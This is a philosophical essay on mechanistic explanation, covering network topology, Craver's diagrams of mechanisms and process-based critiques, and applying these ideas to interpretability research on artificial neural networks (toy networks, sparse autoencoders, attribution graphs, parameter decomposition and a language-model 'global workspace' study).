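Mechanists have not agreed on how to fit network shape into their account. They usually explain the behaviour of a whole by the properties of its components, but average route length is a property of the whole network. Zednik treats topological explanations as sketches of mechanisms, which suggests that replacing the topological terms with descriptions of particular parts and connections would improve them. Often it would not. A list of every acquaintance in a town would not better explain why a disease spread quickly there, and another town with a completely different list could have had the same epidemic.

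Matej Kohár and Krickel offer a way around this problem in a 2021 account of when a mechanistic explanation is complete. On their account, to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we compare the actual mechanism with the most similar one that would have produced the alternative, and keep only the differences that all mechanisms for the alternative share. Sometimes a topological term best describes the remaining differences.

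Research on Alzheimer's disease shows how this could work. Yu and colleagues (2017) measured how closely the activity of 90 brain regions was synchronised, in five frequency bands. The hubs, which are the regions that are normally best connected, were the most disrupted in patients, and patients whose hubs were less well connected did worse on cognitive tests. A greater loss of hub connections could explain why some patients have cognitive deficits and others do not. The exact connections in each patient's brain would add little to this explanation, because they differ from one patient to the next.

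By Craver's standard, however, this study does not yet explain the deficits. Its links are degrees of synchrony, which may not reflect signals passing between regions, and the damage that causes the deficits could also cause the loss of hubs. A topological term can be the right way to describe what all the patients share, but we would still need to know that it describes a causal network.

Defenders of topological explanation see these attempts as a concession. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski largely identify organisation with network structure, and if organisation in that sense can explain, then so can network shape. Philosophers are still extending the debate, most recently to artificial networks, as in Rabiza (2026), *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*.

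The dispute is partly about whether to call such explanations mechanistic and partly about what the mathematics contributes. The proof that three inverters in a ring cannot settle uses no physics, so no further fact about silicon or proteins would make it more certain. A defender of topological explanation can fairly say that the proof is what makes the result intelligible. But the proof applies to a particular circuit only if each component reverses its input and passes the result to the next, which we have to establish by experiment.

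## Diagrams of objects and diagrams of processes

Philosophers usually introduce mechanisms with a drawing as well as a definition, and the best-known one comes from Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007). A large ellipse at the top, labelled "S ψ-ing", represents a system and its behaviour. Smaller ellipses below it, inside another outline, represent the parts and what they do, and are labelled "X₁ φ₁-ing", "X₂ φ₂-ing" and so on. Arrows run between the small ellipses, and dotted lines connect the top ellipse to the group beneath it. For the worm, we could write "worm backing up when touched" in the top ellipse and "AVM firing", "AVD firing" and "muscles contracting" in the small ones.

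The drawing gets a lot right. Every label pairs a thing with an activity, which distinguishes the drawing from a parts list. PVM is inside the worm but contributes nothing to this behaviour, so it doesn't appear in the lower group. The dotted lines look different from the arrows, so readers can distinguish belonging to a whole from acting on it. We can also repeat the pattern by drawing a row of ion channels under AVM.

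Craver now thinks that the drawing misleads people. Craver and colleagues criticise both its outlines and its arrows, and propose a replacement.

### Erosion has no outline

A closed line around S wrongly suggests that every mechanism belongs to a well-defined object and that the phenomenon is always something this object does. There are many exceptions, even in the nervous system. The mechanism of synaptic transmission, for example, includes the end of one neuron, the gap, and a patch of the next neuron, so its border does not match that of any cell.

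Some phenomena do not belong to a definite object. Craver and colleagues give the examples of erosion on a riverbank and Rayleigh scattering, which makes the sky blue. Air molecules scatter light in inverse proportion to the fourth power of its wavelength, so they scatter blue light of 450 nanometres about four times as strongly as red light of 650 nanometres. The molecules and the light interact, but it is hard to name a bounded object whose behaviour this is. We could choose the atmosphere, but it has no sharp edge.

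In a footnote, Craver and colleagues suggest that phenomena are embodied in objects to different degrees. The worm's reversal and the erosion of the riverbank would be near opposite ends of such a scale.

### Arrows that point both ways

The drawing also uses dotted lines for two different relations between parts and wholes. AVM is part of the worm as a wheel is part of a clock, and the part and the whole exist at the same time. AVM's firing is part of the reversal as the first act is part of a play, and it can end long before the reversal does. The arrows stand for spatial, temporal and causal relations all at once.

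Two-way arrows are confusing here because the labels name activities. Between two neurons, such an arrow could mean that each influences the other. But if we take the activities to be single events, the arrow seems to mean that one burst of firing both caused another and was caused by it, which would require influence to run backwards in time.

A companion drawing of experiments, which uses grey arrows for interventions and recordings, caused more trouble. In a top-down experiment, for example, one arrow goes into the large ellipse and another comes out of a small one. Craver and colleagues explain that this can lead readers to conclude that whatever the researcher changes must cause whatever she records, which would mean that a whole acts on its own part. This idea is central to the charge that mutual manipulability is incoherent.

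Craver's 2007 text was clearer than his drawing, which did not label any inputs or outputs. Near the drawing, he wrote that the experiments aim to show that a part's activity lies causally between inputs and outputs, and he warned in a footnote against treating the relation between part and whole as causal.

### A chain from input to output

The replacement diagram runs from left to right, from an input, ψ-in, to an output, ψ-out. Between them, one level down, is a chain of events in which each X does its φ-ing. For the worm, the chain leads from a touch on the head, through the firing of various neurons, to backward movement. There is no outline around the whole, and every arrow points to something later. We can then understand an interlevel experiment as changing one stage and observing another, as the causal betweenness account does.

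The new drawing still has levels. The whole passage from input to output is at a higher level than the events that make it up. The touch and the backward movement are outside that passage, so they are neither above nor below it.

Craver and colleagues admit that this drawing can mislead too. An input or output may involve many entities, and the process between them may branch, rejoin and contain backups, so they suggest that a rope of tangled fibres is often a better image than a chain. The same component may also appear repeatedly, as the heart does in the circulation of the blood. They allow for feedback but think we should lay it out in chronological order.

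Doing this can reveal organisation that a two-way arrow hides. In the last section, two inverters that fed each other alternated forever if they updated together, but settled if one updated slightly before the other. The old drawing would be the same for both cases, with two ellipses and a two-way arrow. If A and B are the outputs of the two inverters, and the small numbers count the steps, the unrolled versions are different:

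- Updating together: A₀ → B₁ → A₂ → B₃, and separately B₀ → A₁ → B₂ → A₃
- A updating first: B₀ → A₁ → B₁ → A₂ → B₂

When the inverters update together, there are two strands that never meet. If both outputs start at 0, nothing makes them differ, so they keep changing together. When A updates first, its starting value has no effect and there is only one strand. Each output in that strand is the opposite of the one before it, so A and B settle on opposite values.

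Unrolling is less convenient for a loop that runs many times. To show ten days of a fruit fly's daily clock, we would need ten copies of the same cycle, and the reader would have to notice that they were copies. The input and output would also be unclear, since the clock keeps running in constant darkness. We could call its state at one moment the input and its state a day later the output, but any other starting moment would do just as well.

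The chain alone does not show which object the events take place in, and the ellipses alone do not show which event came first, so someone can translate one drawing into the other only if they already know the missing facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the old and new drawings interchangeable and adds a third that combines them, but its remark that an adequate view of mechanisms needs some combination of the two perspectives seems closer to the truth.

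### Parts that do not last

Some philosophers think that redrawing the picture does not go far enough. Dupré and Nicholson (2018), in *A Manifesto for a Processual Philosophy of Biology*, argue that living things are processes at every level, and that what we call things are temporarily stable patterns within those processes. This stability lasts minutes for a messenger RNA molecule, a few months for a red blood cell and up to several thousand years for a giant sequoia. They compare an organism to Jupiter's Great Red Spot, a storm that has lasted for centuries by drawing in matter and energy from the winds around it. A hamster has to keep eating and breathing to go on existing, whereas a typewriter can survive unused in an attic for ten years.

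Dupré and Nicholson object that mechanists put things first and treat processes as what things do. Their main example is muscle contraction, which biologists explain by the actions of actin and myosin, two kinds of protein filament. The filaments last much longer than a contraction, so biologists can treat them as fixed parts. But muscle takes far longer to develop, and no filament lasts through all of it. Dupré and Nicholson conclude that mechanisms are simplified cross-sections of living systems, not what organisms are made of. Biologists use them to pick out the causal relations that matter most for controlling a phenomenon.

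Nicholson (2012), in *The concept of mechanism in biology*, had already argued that mechanists confuse different meanings of "mechanism". Biologists use "the rotary mechanism of ATP synthase" for the engine-like workings of an enzyme, and "the mechanism of ATP synthesis" for the steps by which cells make ATP. He thinks the New Mechanists study explanations of the second sort but treat them as if they were real objects of the first sort. Craver's two drawings fit this distinction fairly well, since the ellipses suit the enzyme and the chain suits the synthesis.

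Craver and colleagues are puzzled by the charge that mechanists ignore processes. Processes were central to Salmon's philosophy, and Machamer, Darden and Craver made activities as basic as entities. Craver and colleagues also argue that every mechanism has a process at its core.

This answers the charge that mechanists ignore change, but not the claim that entities are themselves processes. Dupré and Nicholson acknowledge that some mechanists accept both entities and activities, but reply that the activities still play much the same role as the properties of things. Christopher Austin argues that we can have the benefits of a process view without adopting it, and that these benefits depend on the mechanisms the view is supposed to replace. *Substances, Agents and Processes* (2019) defends the view that organisms are substances against Dupré and Nicholson's arguments from biology.

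We can decide what to add to a parts list without settling this dispute. Dupré and Nicholson say that mechanistic explanations work when the parts stay stable enough for as long as the phenomenon lasts. New Mechanists can accept this condition, because they already define a mechanism by its phenomenon. The filaments can be components of the mechanism for contraction and products of the mechanism for muscle growth. Both sides agree that an inventory is not enough. The biologist Paul Weiss, whom Dupré and Nicholson regard as a forerunner, wrote in 1962 that we can define a cell only by the interactions of its compounds, never by a static inventory of them.

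The objection is more serious when a fast process changes the parts that carry it out. Over several weeks of exercise, a muscle's contractions help to increase the amount of actin and myosin in it. An explanation of how training strengthens the muscle has to include both the contractions and the slow change in these filaments. The ellipses cannot show this well. The chain can include later stages with more filaments, but it would not satisfy Dupré and Nicholson, who deny that a process is a series of separate events.

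### What the outline was for

Removing the outline also creates a problem. In the old drawing, a component had to be inside S, which excluded many outside factors that affect the phenomenon. Baumgartner and Casini object that an account without this restriction has trouble counting a bicycle's bottom bracket as a component while excluding gravity. They add that counting only conditions that affect what happens between the pedalling and the movement would not help, because the wind does that too.

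Craver and colleagues, following Leuridan, regard the old requirement as uninformative. If S is just a name for everything involved in the phenomenon, it is trivial to say that a component is part of S.

The requirement is trivial if we draw the outline around the mechanism, but not if S is the worm, because we can find the edges of a worm without knowing how it reverses. A crawling worm needs a surface to push against, but the outline lets us exclude that surface from the components.

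Drawing an object's outline is useful only when the phenomenon is something that the object does. Tree roots can hold a riverbank together and slow its erosion, and a geologist has to decide whether they are part of the mechanism or a condition under which it works. Neither style of diagram settles that question. We could use different styles for different cases, drawing the worm's chain of events inside an outline of the worm and leaving out the outline for the riverbank's erosion.

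### What biologists draw

Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2013), in *Diagrams as Vehicles for Scientific Reasoning*, argue that biologists use diagrams to reason as well as to communicate. The published version, *Diagrams as Tools for Scientific Reasoning* (Abrahamsen and Bechtel, 2014), distinguishes diagrams that present a phenomenon, diagrams of explanatory relations (what depends on what), and diagrams of the organised parts and operations of a proposed mechanism. According to Bechtel, in *Diagrammatic Reasoning*, cognitive scientists have found that a diagram on paper allows different reasoning from one we only imagine.

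The fruit fly's daily clock shows how these diagrams differ. To present the phenomenon, researchers often use an actogram, which has one row for each day and a mark wherever the fly was active. If the fly's clock has a period of 23.5 hours, its activity begins half an hour earlier in each row, so the marks form a slanting band. This pattern would be easier to miss in a long list of times.

A graph that compares normal flies with flies that have mutations in the *per* gene is a diagram of an explanatory relation. Some of these mutants have a cycle of about 19 hours and others of about 28. The graph shows that the gene affects the length of the cycle, but not how. To show how, we need a diagram of the mechanism that includes the gene, its protein PER, and PER's inhibition of the gene.

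Most formats show only some kinds of organisation:

| Format | Spatial | Temporal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical drawing | position, shape and orientation | usually none | only what we can guess from the positions |
| Timeline | none | order and duration | none |
| Wiring diagram | usually little | none, unless someone adds delays | what acts on what, and often whether it excites or inhibits |
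| Phase plot | none | the order of a system's states, but not how fast it passes through them | none directly |

An anatomical drawing of one of the fly's clock cells can show that PER must enter the nucleus to reach its gene. A timeline can show that the messenger RNA peaks several hours before the protein. But a timeline can also make something irrelevant look like a step in the mechanism. Franklin-Hall's vibrating membrane, for example, would appear on a timeline of the synapse.

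A wiring diagram shows the clock's feedback loop most clearly, and philosophers who study network motifs rely on such diagrams. A phase plot shows whether the swings in PER will continue, which a wiring diagram does not. It plots the amount of messenger RNA against the amount of protein, with a moving point representing the state of the system. The swings continue if the point keeps going round a closed curve, and die away if it spirals inwards and stops.

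Unlike a wiring diagram, a phase plot can therefore distinguish the two versions of the gene ring in the last section. But it shows the behaviour that results from the organisation, and circuits with different wiring can produce very similar curves, so a reader could not tell from the plot alone which gene represses which.

### Misstated or left out

If we take their outline literally, Craver's ellipses get the boundary of the mechanism wrong in the riverbank case, but not how its components are organised. The two-way arrows are easier to defend. Two neurons can influence each other at different times, and a two-way arrow between them is then accurate but leaves out the timing. It implies backward causation only if we take each label to stand for a single event.

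The better criticism is therefore that the ellipses leave out organisation. If the same arrow can mean "is next to", "happens before" or "acts on", a reader must already know the mechanism to tell which it means. Adding such arrows to a list of the worm's neurons would show that the neurons are related, but not how.

The chain is much better at showing time and causal order, but it leaves out most of the spatial organisation. At a synapse, for example, it can show that transmitter binds to the receptors, but not that binding depends on the binding sites facing the gap. Taken literally, a chain can also misstate causal organisation, because removing any link in a single chain should stop the output. Someone who drew the regulation of the blood as a chain through the left kidney would wrongly expect regulation to fail when a surgeon removed that kidney.

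## Parts, activities and organisation in artificial neural networks

The file that stores an artificial neural network lists all its connections and their strengths, whereas no diagram of the worm's nervous system gives the strength of every connection. Engineers can also run the network on the same input as often as they like and record everything that happens. Jonas and Kording knew as much about their microprocessor, but their methods still did not find its adders, so we should not expect a complete record to explain a network by itself.

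An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit holds a number, its activation, and each connection between units has a number called a weight. A unit multiplies each activation it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule to the total. For example, it may output 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Engineers choose the layout, but a training procedure sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them until the outputs are close to the desired ones.

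### Six weights

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and two hidden units that both add up the inputs. One hidden unit, Low, fires (outputs 1) when the sum exceeds 0.5, and the other, High, fires when it exceeds 1.5. The output unit subtracts High's activation from Low's and fires when the result exceeds 0.5.

| Inputs | Low | High | Output | Output with its two weights swapped |
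|---|---|---|---|---|
| both off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| exactly one on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| both on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Low fires when at least one input is on, High fires when both are, and the output unit fires when exactly one is. Five of the network's six weights are 1, and the weight from High to the output unit is −1. If we swap the two weights into the output unit, that unit subtracts Low from High. The result is never above 0, so the output unit never fires. An inventory of the units, thresholds and weights is the same for both networks.

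We can extend this into a fuller version of Wimsatt's rearrangement test, which asks whether a property survives when we shuffle the parts. There are six places to put the −1, and they give five different results:

| Connection with the weight −1 | When the output fires |
|---|---|
| High to output | exactly one input is on |
| Low to output | never |
| x₁ to Low | x₂ is on |
| x₂ to Low | x₁ is on |
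| x₁ to High, or x₂ to High | at least one input is on |

As with the heap of stones, whether organisation matters depends on the property. The activations of Low and High add up to the number of inputs that are on. Swapping the two units' thresholds would leave this sum unchanged, but the output unit would never fire.

Swapping two whole units along with all their connections doesn't change what the network computes, because it is the same network drawn in another order. We could draw a layer of ten hidden units in 3,628,800 orders. Unlike at a synapse, position doesn't matter here, because the connections alone determine which units act on which. The network's organisation therefore consists of its connections and the order in which the layers run.

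Most current language models are transformers, a kind of network whose organisation is more flexible. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Some parts of a layer work on each token's list separately, while *attention heads* move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head gives each token a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If two tokens had scores of 2 and 0, the head would take about 88% of its information from the first and 12% from the second.

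Training fixes the weights, but these shares depend on the text, so which tokens influence which others changes from sentence to sentence. Similarly, a worm's response to touch depends on whether it is already turning.

### What philosophers count as the parts

Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that researchers should study a sufficiently complex AI system as biologists study an organism. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find the mechanisms inside trained networks. They think it should describe a network's *functional organisation*, by which they mean the organised activities of the components that matter for the network's function.

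Methods that explain one decision at a time can show what affected a model's answer without showing why. If someone fools the image model CLIP by sticking a label that reads "phone" on an apple, such a method can highlight the label as the part that affected the answer. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found units that respond both to pictures and to written words, which makes the mistake easy to predict.

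The main example is a circuit for detecting curves, which Chris Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. A circuit is a part of a network's computation, including its connections, that researchers propose as the mechanism for one behaviour. The curve circuit spans five early layers and has about 50,000 weights. Units that respond to simple stripes feed units that respond to lines and rough curves, and these feed the curve detectors.

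One of Olah's colleagues then followed this description to set the weights of a new network by hand, and the new network responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, one that the description would probably have failed if it had been wrong. The result is good evidence that this organisation is enough to detect curves. Differently wired networks can behave alike, so similar responses alone would not show that the original works the same way. However, the researchers had also traced the original's connections.

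Rabiza (2026) applies Machamer, Darden and Craver's vocabulary to networks more directly in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI). His entities include neurons, connections, filters and circuits, and his activities include convolution, in which a small filter slides across an image to detect a pattern. A run of an image classifier has set-up conditions, such as loading the weights, and ends when the network assigns a probability to each label.

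Rabiza also mentions activities that take place during training, such as backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each weight. These activities are components of the mechanism by which the network learns, but they have stopped by the time the trained network classifies a photograph. In an explanation of that classification they are earlier causes rather than components, like the growth of the worm's touch neurons in the embryo.

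These philosophers accept many kinds of things as parts. Kästner and Crook accept any structure that serves a function, including a pattern spread over many units. Rabiza accepts neurons, layers, circuits and patterns of activation, though he thinks that studying a neuron in isolation seldom shows what it contributes. His list mixes levels, since a circuit contains neurons, but this is not a problem as long as we say which phenomenon we are explaining at each step.

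Many interpretability researchers assume instead that the basic parts are *features*, but they use this word in two ways. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) separate the two uses with a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The *vehicle* is whatever in the network carries the information, such as a direction in the space of possible activations. The *content* is what the information is about, such as curves or the Golden Gate Bridge. We can ask about either one without knowing the other.

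Only a feature's vehicle could be a component, since what the feature represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, is not inside the network. The vehicle is a direction in activation space, but a direction is an odd sort of entity. It seems better to treat a population of units as the entity and its pattern of activation as its activity. The same units then take part in many features, just as the worm's RIM neurons take part in two mechanisms by doing different things in each.

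Researchers disagree more sharply about whether a network has one correct set of parts. Williams and colleagues think researchers should stop assuming that it does and instead judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, so different purposes may call for different parts. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi put more emphasis on what is already in the network. In a 2025 paper on the philosophy of the field, they argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and they require a mechanistic explanation to be ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist. These views are compatible if a network really has several sets of parts, but a researcher's response to two conflicting decompositions will depend on which view she holds.

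### Dictionaries of features

Single units often make poor parts because a network can represent more features than it has units. For example, a network with two units can represent three features as directions 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). To read off the features, we take the dot product of these activations with each direction, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If we ignore the negative numbers, only the first feature remains.

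This arrangement is called *superposition*, and it works as long as few features are present at once. If all three are present equally, they cancel out and the activations are zero. Neither unit stands for any one feature, so the units are hard to interpret when examined separately.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller piece of machinery that researchers train to undo superposition. It takes the network's activations x and tries to rebuild them as a sum of directions dᵢ, each with a strength fᵢ that cannot be negative. Training minimises

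‖x − Σfᵢdᵢ‖² + λΣfᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The result is a dictionary, which may have millions of entries for a large model.

In the six-weight network, the activations of Low and High are (0, 0), (1, 0) or (1, 1). One possible dictionary for these activations has a feature for each unit, meaning "at least one input is on" and "both inputs are on". Another has the direction (1, 0) for "exactly one input is on" and a diagonal direction for "both inputs are on". Both dictionaries can rebuild the activations perfectly. When both inputs are on, the feature strengths add up to 2 in the first dictionary but only about 1.4 in the second, so training would favour the second.

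But the network with swapped output weights would have exactly the same dictionary, because the swap does not affect the hidden units. It too would have a feature for "exactly one input is on", although its output never fires. The dictionary therefore cannot explain why one network detects a single input and the other detects nothing. Its features are better parts than the units, but it only lists them. Explaining how they affect one another and the output also requires the weights.

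A further problem with real dictionaries is that their entries are not always basic units. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries on a small language model and found one feature for text in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. In a dictionary eight times as large, this feature split into three, one of which responded mainly to the digits. Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) showed that some entries break down into others. For example, an "Einstein" feature was partly made up of features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

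Researchers often treat such splitting as a sign that they have not yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists also describe organisms at several levels without thinking that only one is real. This reply is fair if the finer features are components of the coarse one, as ion channels are of a neuron. It is less clear that "Germany" is a component of "Einstein", since the dictionary doesn't show whether the network uses one to compute the other.

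### From Dallas to Austin

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which takes a dictionary of features and adds the connections between them. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using *attribution graphs*, in which the nodes are features and the arrows show how strongly one feature contributed to another on a particular prompt.

To draw a graph, they replaced some of the model's calculations with features trained to have nearly the same effects. They then ran the prompt and fixed the attention shares at their values from that run. With those fixed, each feature's direct effect on a later one is its activation multiplied by a number that depends on the weights. They kept the arrows for the strongest effects and grouped similar features by hand.

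In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it output "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that promote the name of a capital, and the two groups together promoted "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, the output changed to "Sacramento". The graph also had a weaker arrow directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have combined two-step reasoning with a memorised association.

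This graph resembles the chain in Craver's newer diagram, and it is much closer to a mechanistic explanation than a dictionary is. But Lindsey and colleagues said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. The graphs also describe the replacement features, which do not reproduce the model's activations exactly.

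The main gap in the account of organisation is how attention heads select where to take information from. Because the researchers held the attention shares fixed, a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the heads took it from there. In some tasks, such as picking the right option in a multiple-choice question, this selection may be most of the computation. Later in 2025, Harish Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic partly filled the gap by splitting each attention score between two tokens into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token.

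Another limitation, which Anthropic's researchers also acknowledged, is that inactive features are easy to miss. If we draw a graph for the six-weight network when only x₁ is on, the arrows run from x₁ to Low and from Low to the output. High doesn't appear because it isn't firing. We would get the same graph from the version that fires when *at least* one input is on. Their outputs differ only when both inputs are on, so we couldn't identify the network from a single graph drawn with one input on.

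### Splitting the weights

Attribution graphs start from activations and work out how they affect one another. *Parameter decomposition* starts from the weights, which produce the activations. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed it in January 2025. Their method splits the network's weights into pieces that add up to the originals, so that each piece is as simple as possible and the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.

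In a revised method that Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey published that June, each piece reads one direction in a layer's input and writes one direction in its output. The six-weight network shows why this can help. Its input weights form the grid

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1 |
| High | 1 | 1 |

These four numbers make up a single piece, which adds the two inputs and sends the total to both hidden units. The output weights make up another piece, which subtracts High from Low, or Low from High when the weights are swapped. So unlike a dictionary of the hidden activations, a decomposition of the weights distinguishes the two networks.

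The pieces are also closer to activities than to entities, since each one describes something the network does to its activations. This gives the method an advantage over a list of units or features. We still need the thresholds and have to work out how the pieces in one layer affect those in the next.

Braun and colleagues tested their method on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network represented five features with only two units, and the method recovered a separate component for each feature. The later paper reported that the original method required too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings for practical use, and that the new method could handle slightly larger and more complex models.

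Parameter decomposition offers a general rule for dividing a system into parts, which Franklin-Hall could not find in the mechanists' writings. It does not fully answer her criticism, because researchers must still choose and defend a measure of simplicity. A measure gains some support when the parts it yields match known mechanisms in small networks, but another kind of network might need a different measure.

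### A shared workspace

The methods so far break a network into parts, but Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, make a claim about how a model's computation is organised as a whole. They draw on global workspace theory from neuroscience, which holds that the brain has many specialised processes that mostly work separately, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, contrasts planning a shopping trip with adjusting your posture without noticing. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have experiences.

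They look for the workspace with a method they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Suppose we make a small change to the residual stream h at layer ℓ and token t. This changes the residual stream in the final layer, at that token and at later ones, and so changes which words the model is likely to produce. The lens averages these effects:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t)

The average covers all pairs of tokens in a thousand sample texts in which t′ is at or after t. Combining J_ℓ with the model's final step, which turns the residual stream into scores for words, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. An activation that points strongly in the direction for "spider" would tend to make the model say "spider" at some point, across many contexts. The *J-space* consists of activations built from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

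Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions for more than producing output. Given a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and "spider" appears in the lens although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the expected answer 70% of the time.

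The lens can also show temporal order. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the lens first, followed by 42 several layers later and then 49. A dictionary might contain all three numbers without showing the order in which the model computed them.

A workspace should also make one piece of information available to many processes. To test this, the researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and did the same with other countries, months, animals and numbers. The model gave the expected new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps between countries worked best and swaps between numbers worked poorly. This supports the idea of a shared format for some concepts, but not for all.

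The J-space also seems to matter for some tasks and not others. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French when asked to name the language, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it continued the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was in the lens in every case. It was therefore a component of the mechanism for naming the language but apparently not of the one for writing in it.

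Some of the evidence comes from the model's wiring. A small set of attention heads, 1% of those in the layers concerned, copies J-space directions from token to token especially strongly and faithfully. In one experiment, researchers added a concept to the model's activations and asked the model whether it detected anything unusual. It named the concept 54% of the time with all heads active, but only 9% with these heads switched off. Switching off other heads did not have this effect. In ordinary text, switching off these heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the other heads.

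Attribution graphs had already traced hidden multi-step reasoning, as *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, points out. The workspace paper adds a pattern that may hold across many prompts, in which many circuits write to and read from the same set of directions. This organisation is more general than the route from Dallas to Austin.

The lens also leaves out much of the detail of this organisation. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it treats the workspace as a "bag of concepts", so the readout at any one moment is itself a list of parts. A readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how these concepts are related, just as one containing "dog", "bites" and "man" would not show who bit whom.

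In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms. He puts the J-lens among those that find variables, so we should not expect it to show much about how the model computes them. Nanda wrote the review at Anthropic's invitation, but he repeated the main experiments on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and found that the core claims held up.

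Nanda considers a simpler explanation for some of the swaps. The model might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" and arrive at Paris in one step, without first working out that champagne comes from France. Swapping "France" would then work only because it also alters "Paris". Gurnee and colleagues have evidence against this, since swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer. But in some of the Qwen prompts Nanda examined, the two swaps worked about equally well. He still thinks the simpler explanation is unlikely, and finds the arithmetic result especially hard to explain that way.

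It is less certain how closely this organisation resembles a brain's. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, and their colleagues call the discovery a landmark. But they note that the brain's workspace is thought to depend on dedicated neurons with long fibres, whereas the J-space uses the same units as everything else. The brain also sustains a thought through loops of activity, which are largely absent when a transformer processes a token. The comparison, if it holds, applies more to what the organisation achieves than to its parts.

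The lens may also be biased towards certain features. Ostrow, Qian and Liu (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show mathematically that it responds more strongly to "coherent" features, roughly those whose effects grow consistently as they pass through the network. In a small transformer, making features more or less coherent changed how strongly the lens responded to them, as the theory predicted. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether such features must form a workspace. A bias of this kind does not undermine the swaps, which do change the model's answers, but it makes a feature's absence from the lens weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

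Gurnee and colleagues also do not know what causes a concept to enter the J-space. They found that a model can track the length of a line of text without any number appearing in the lens, and that the number appears when someone asks for it. Something in the model responds to the question by putting the count into a form that other circuits can use. Machamer, Darden and Craver thought we need a verb for the arrows in a diagram of a mechanism, and nobody has yet supplied one for this step.

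## Tests of constitutive relevance in artificial neural networks

Researchers test a proposed circuit for some behaviour of a neural network mainly by intervening. *Ablation* removes or neutralises a component, and *activation patching* copies a component's activity from one run of the network into another. Researchers also record activations while changing the input.

These methods resemble the inhibition, stimulation and recording experiments in Craver and colleagues' 2021 criterion. They were writing about animals and bicycles, so applying their conditions to networks extends their account. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) see "appealing parallels" between ablation and standard methods in neuroscience.

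We can try all three methods on the six-weight network from the last section, where Low makes the output fire when either input is on and High stops the output from firing when both are. Suppose we want to explain why the output stops firing when the second input turns on.

| Experiment | Method | Result for High |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition | Ablation | With both inputs on, holding High at 0 makes the output fire |
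| Stimulation | Patching | With one input on, copying in High's activation from a run with both on silences the output |
| Recording | Reading activations | High goes from 0 to 1 when the second input comes on |

High passes all three tests. It also meets the matching condition, because it takes the values 0 and 1 in ordinary runs.

### States the network never enters

Ablating a unit often changes its activation more than normal use ever does. If the activation normally varies between 4 and 6, setting it to 0 may reveal little about what the unit normally does. Researchers can avoid this by copying in the value the unit has on a different input. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call this an *interchange intervention* and point out that it uses only values the network reaches on actual inputs.

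But ordinary values can still form an unusual combination. In the version of the six-weight network with its output weights swapped, the output unit subtracts Low from High and doesn't fire for any input. Suppose we run this version with both inputs off, and copy in High's activation from a run with both on. Low is now 0 and High is 1, so the output fires. High can be 0 or 1 in normal use, but it is never 1 while Low is 0, so the experiment has produced behaviour that no input produces.

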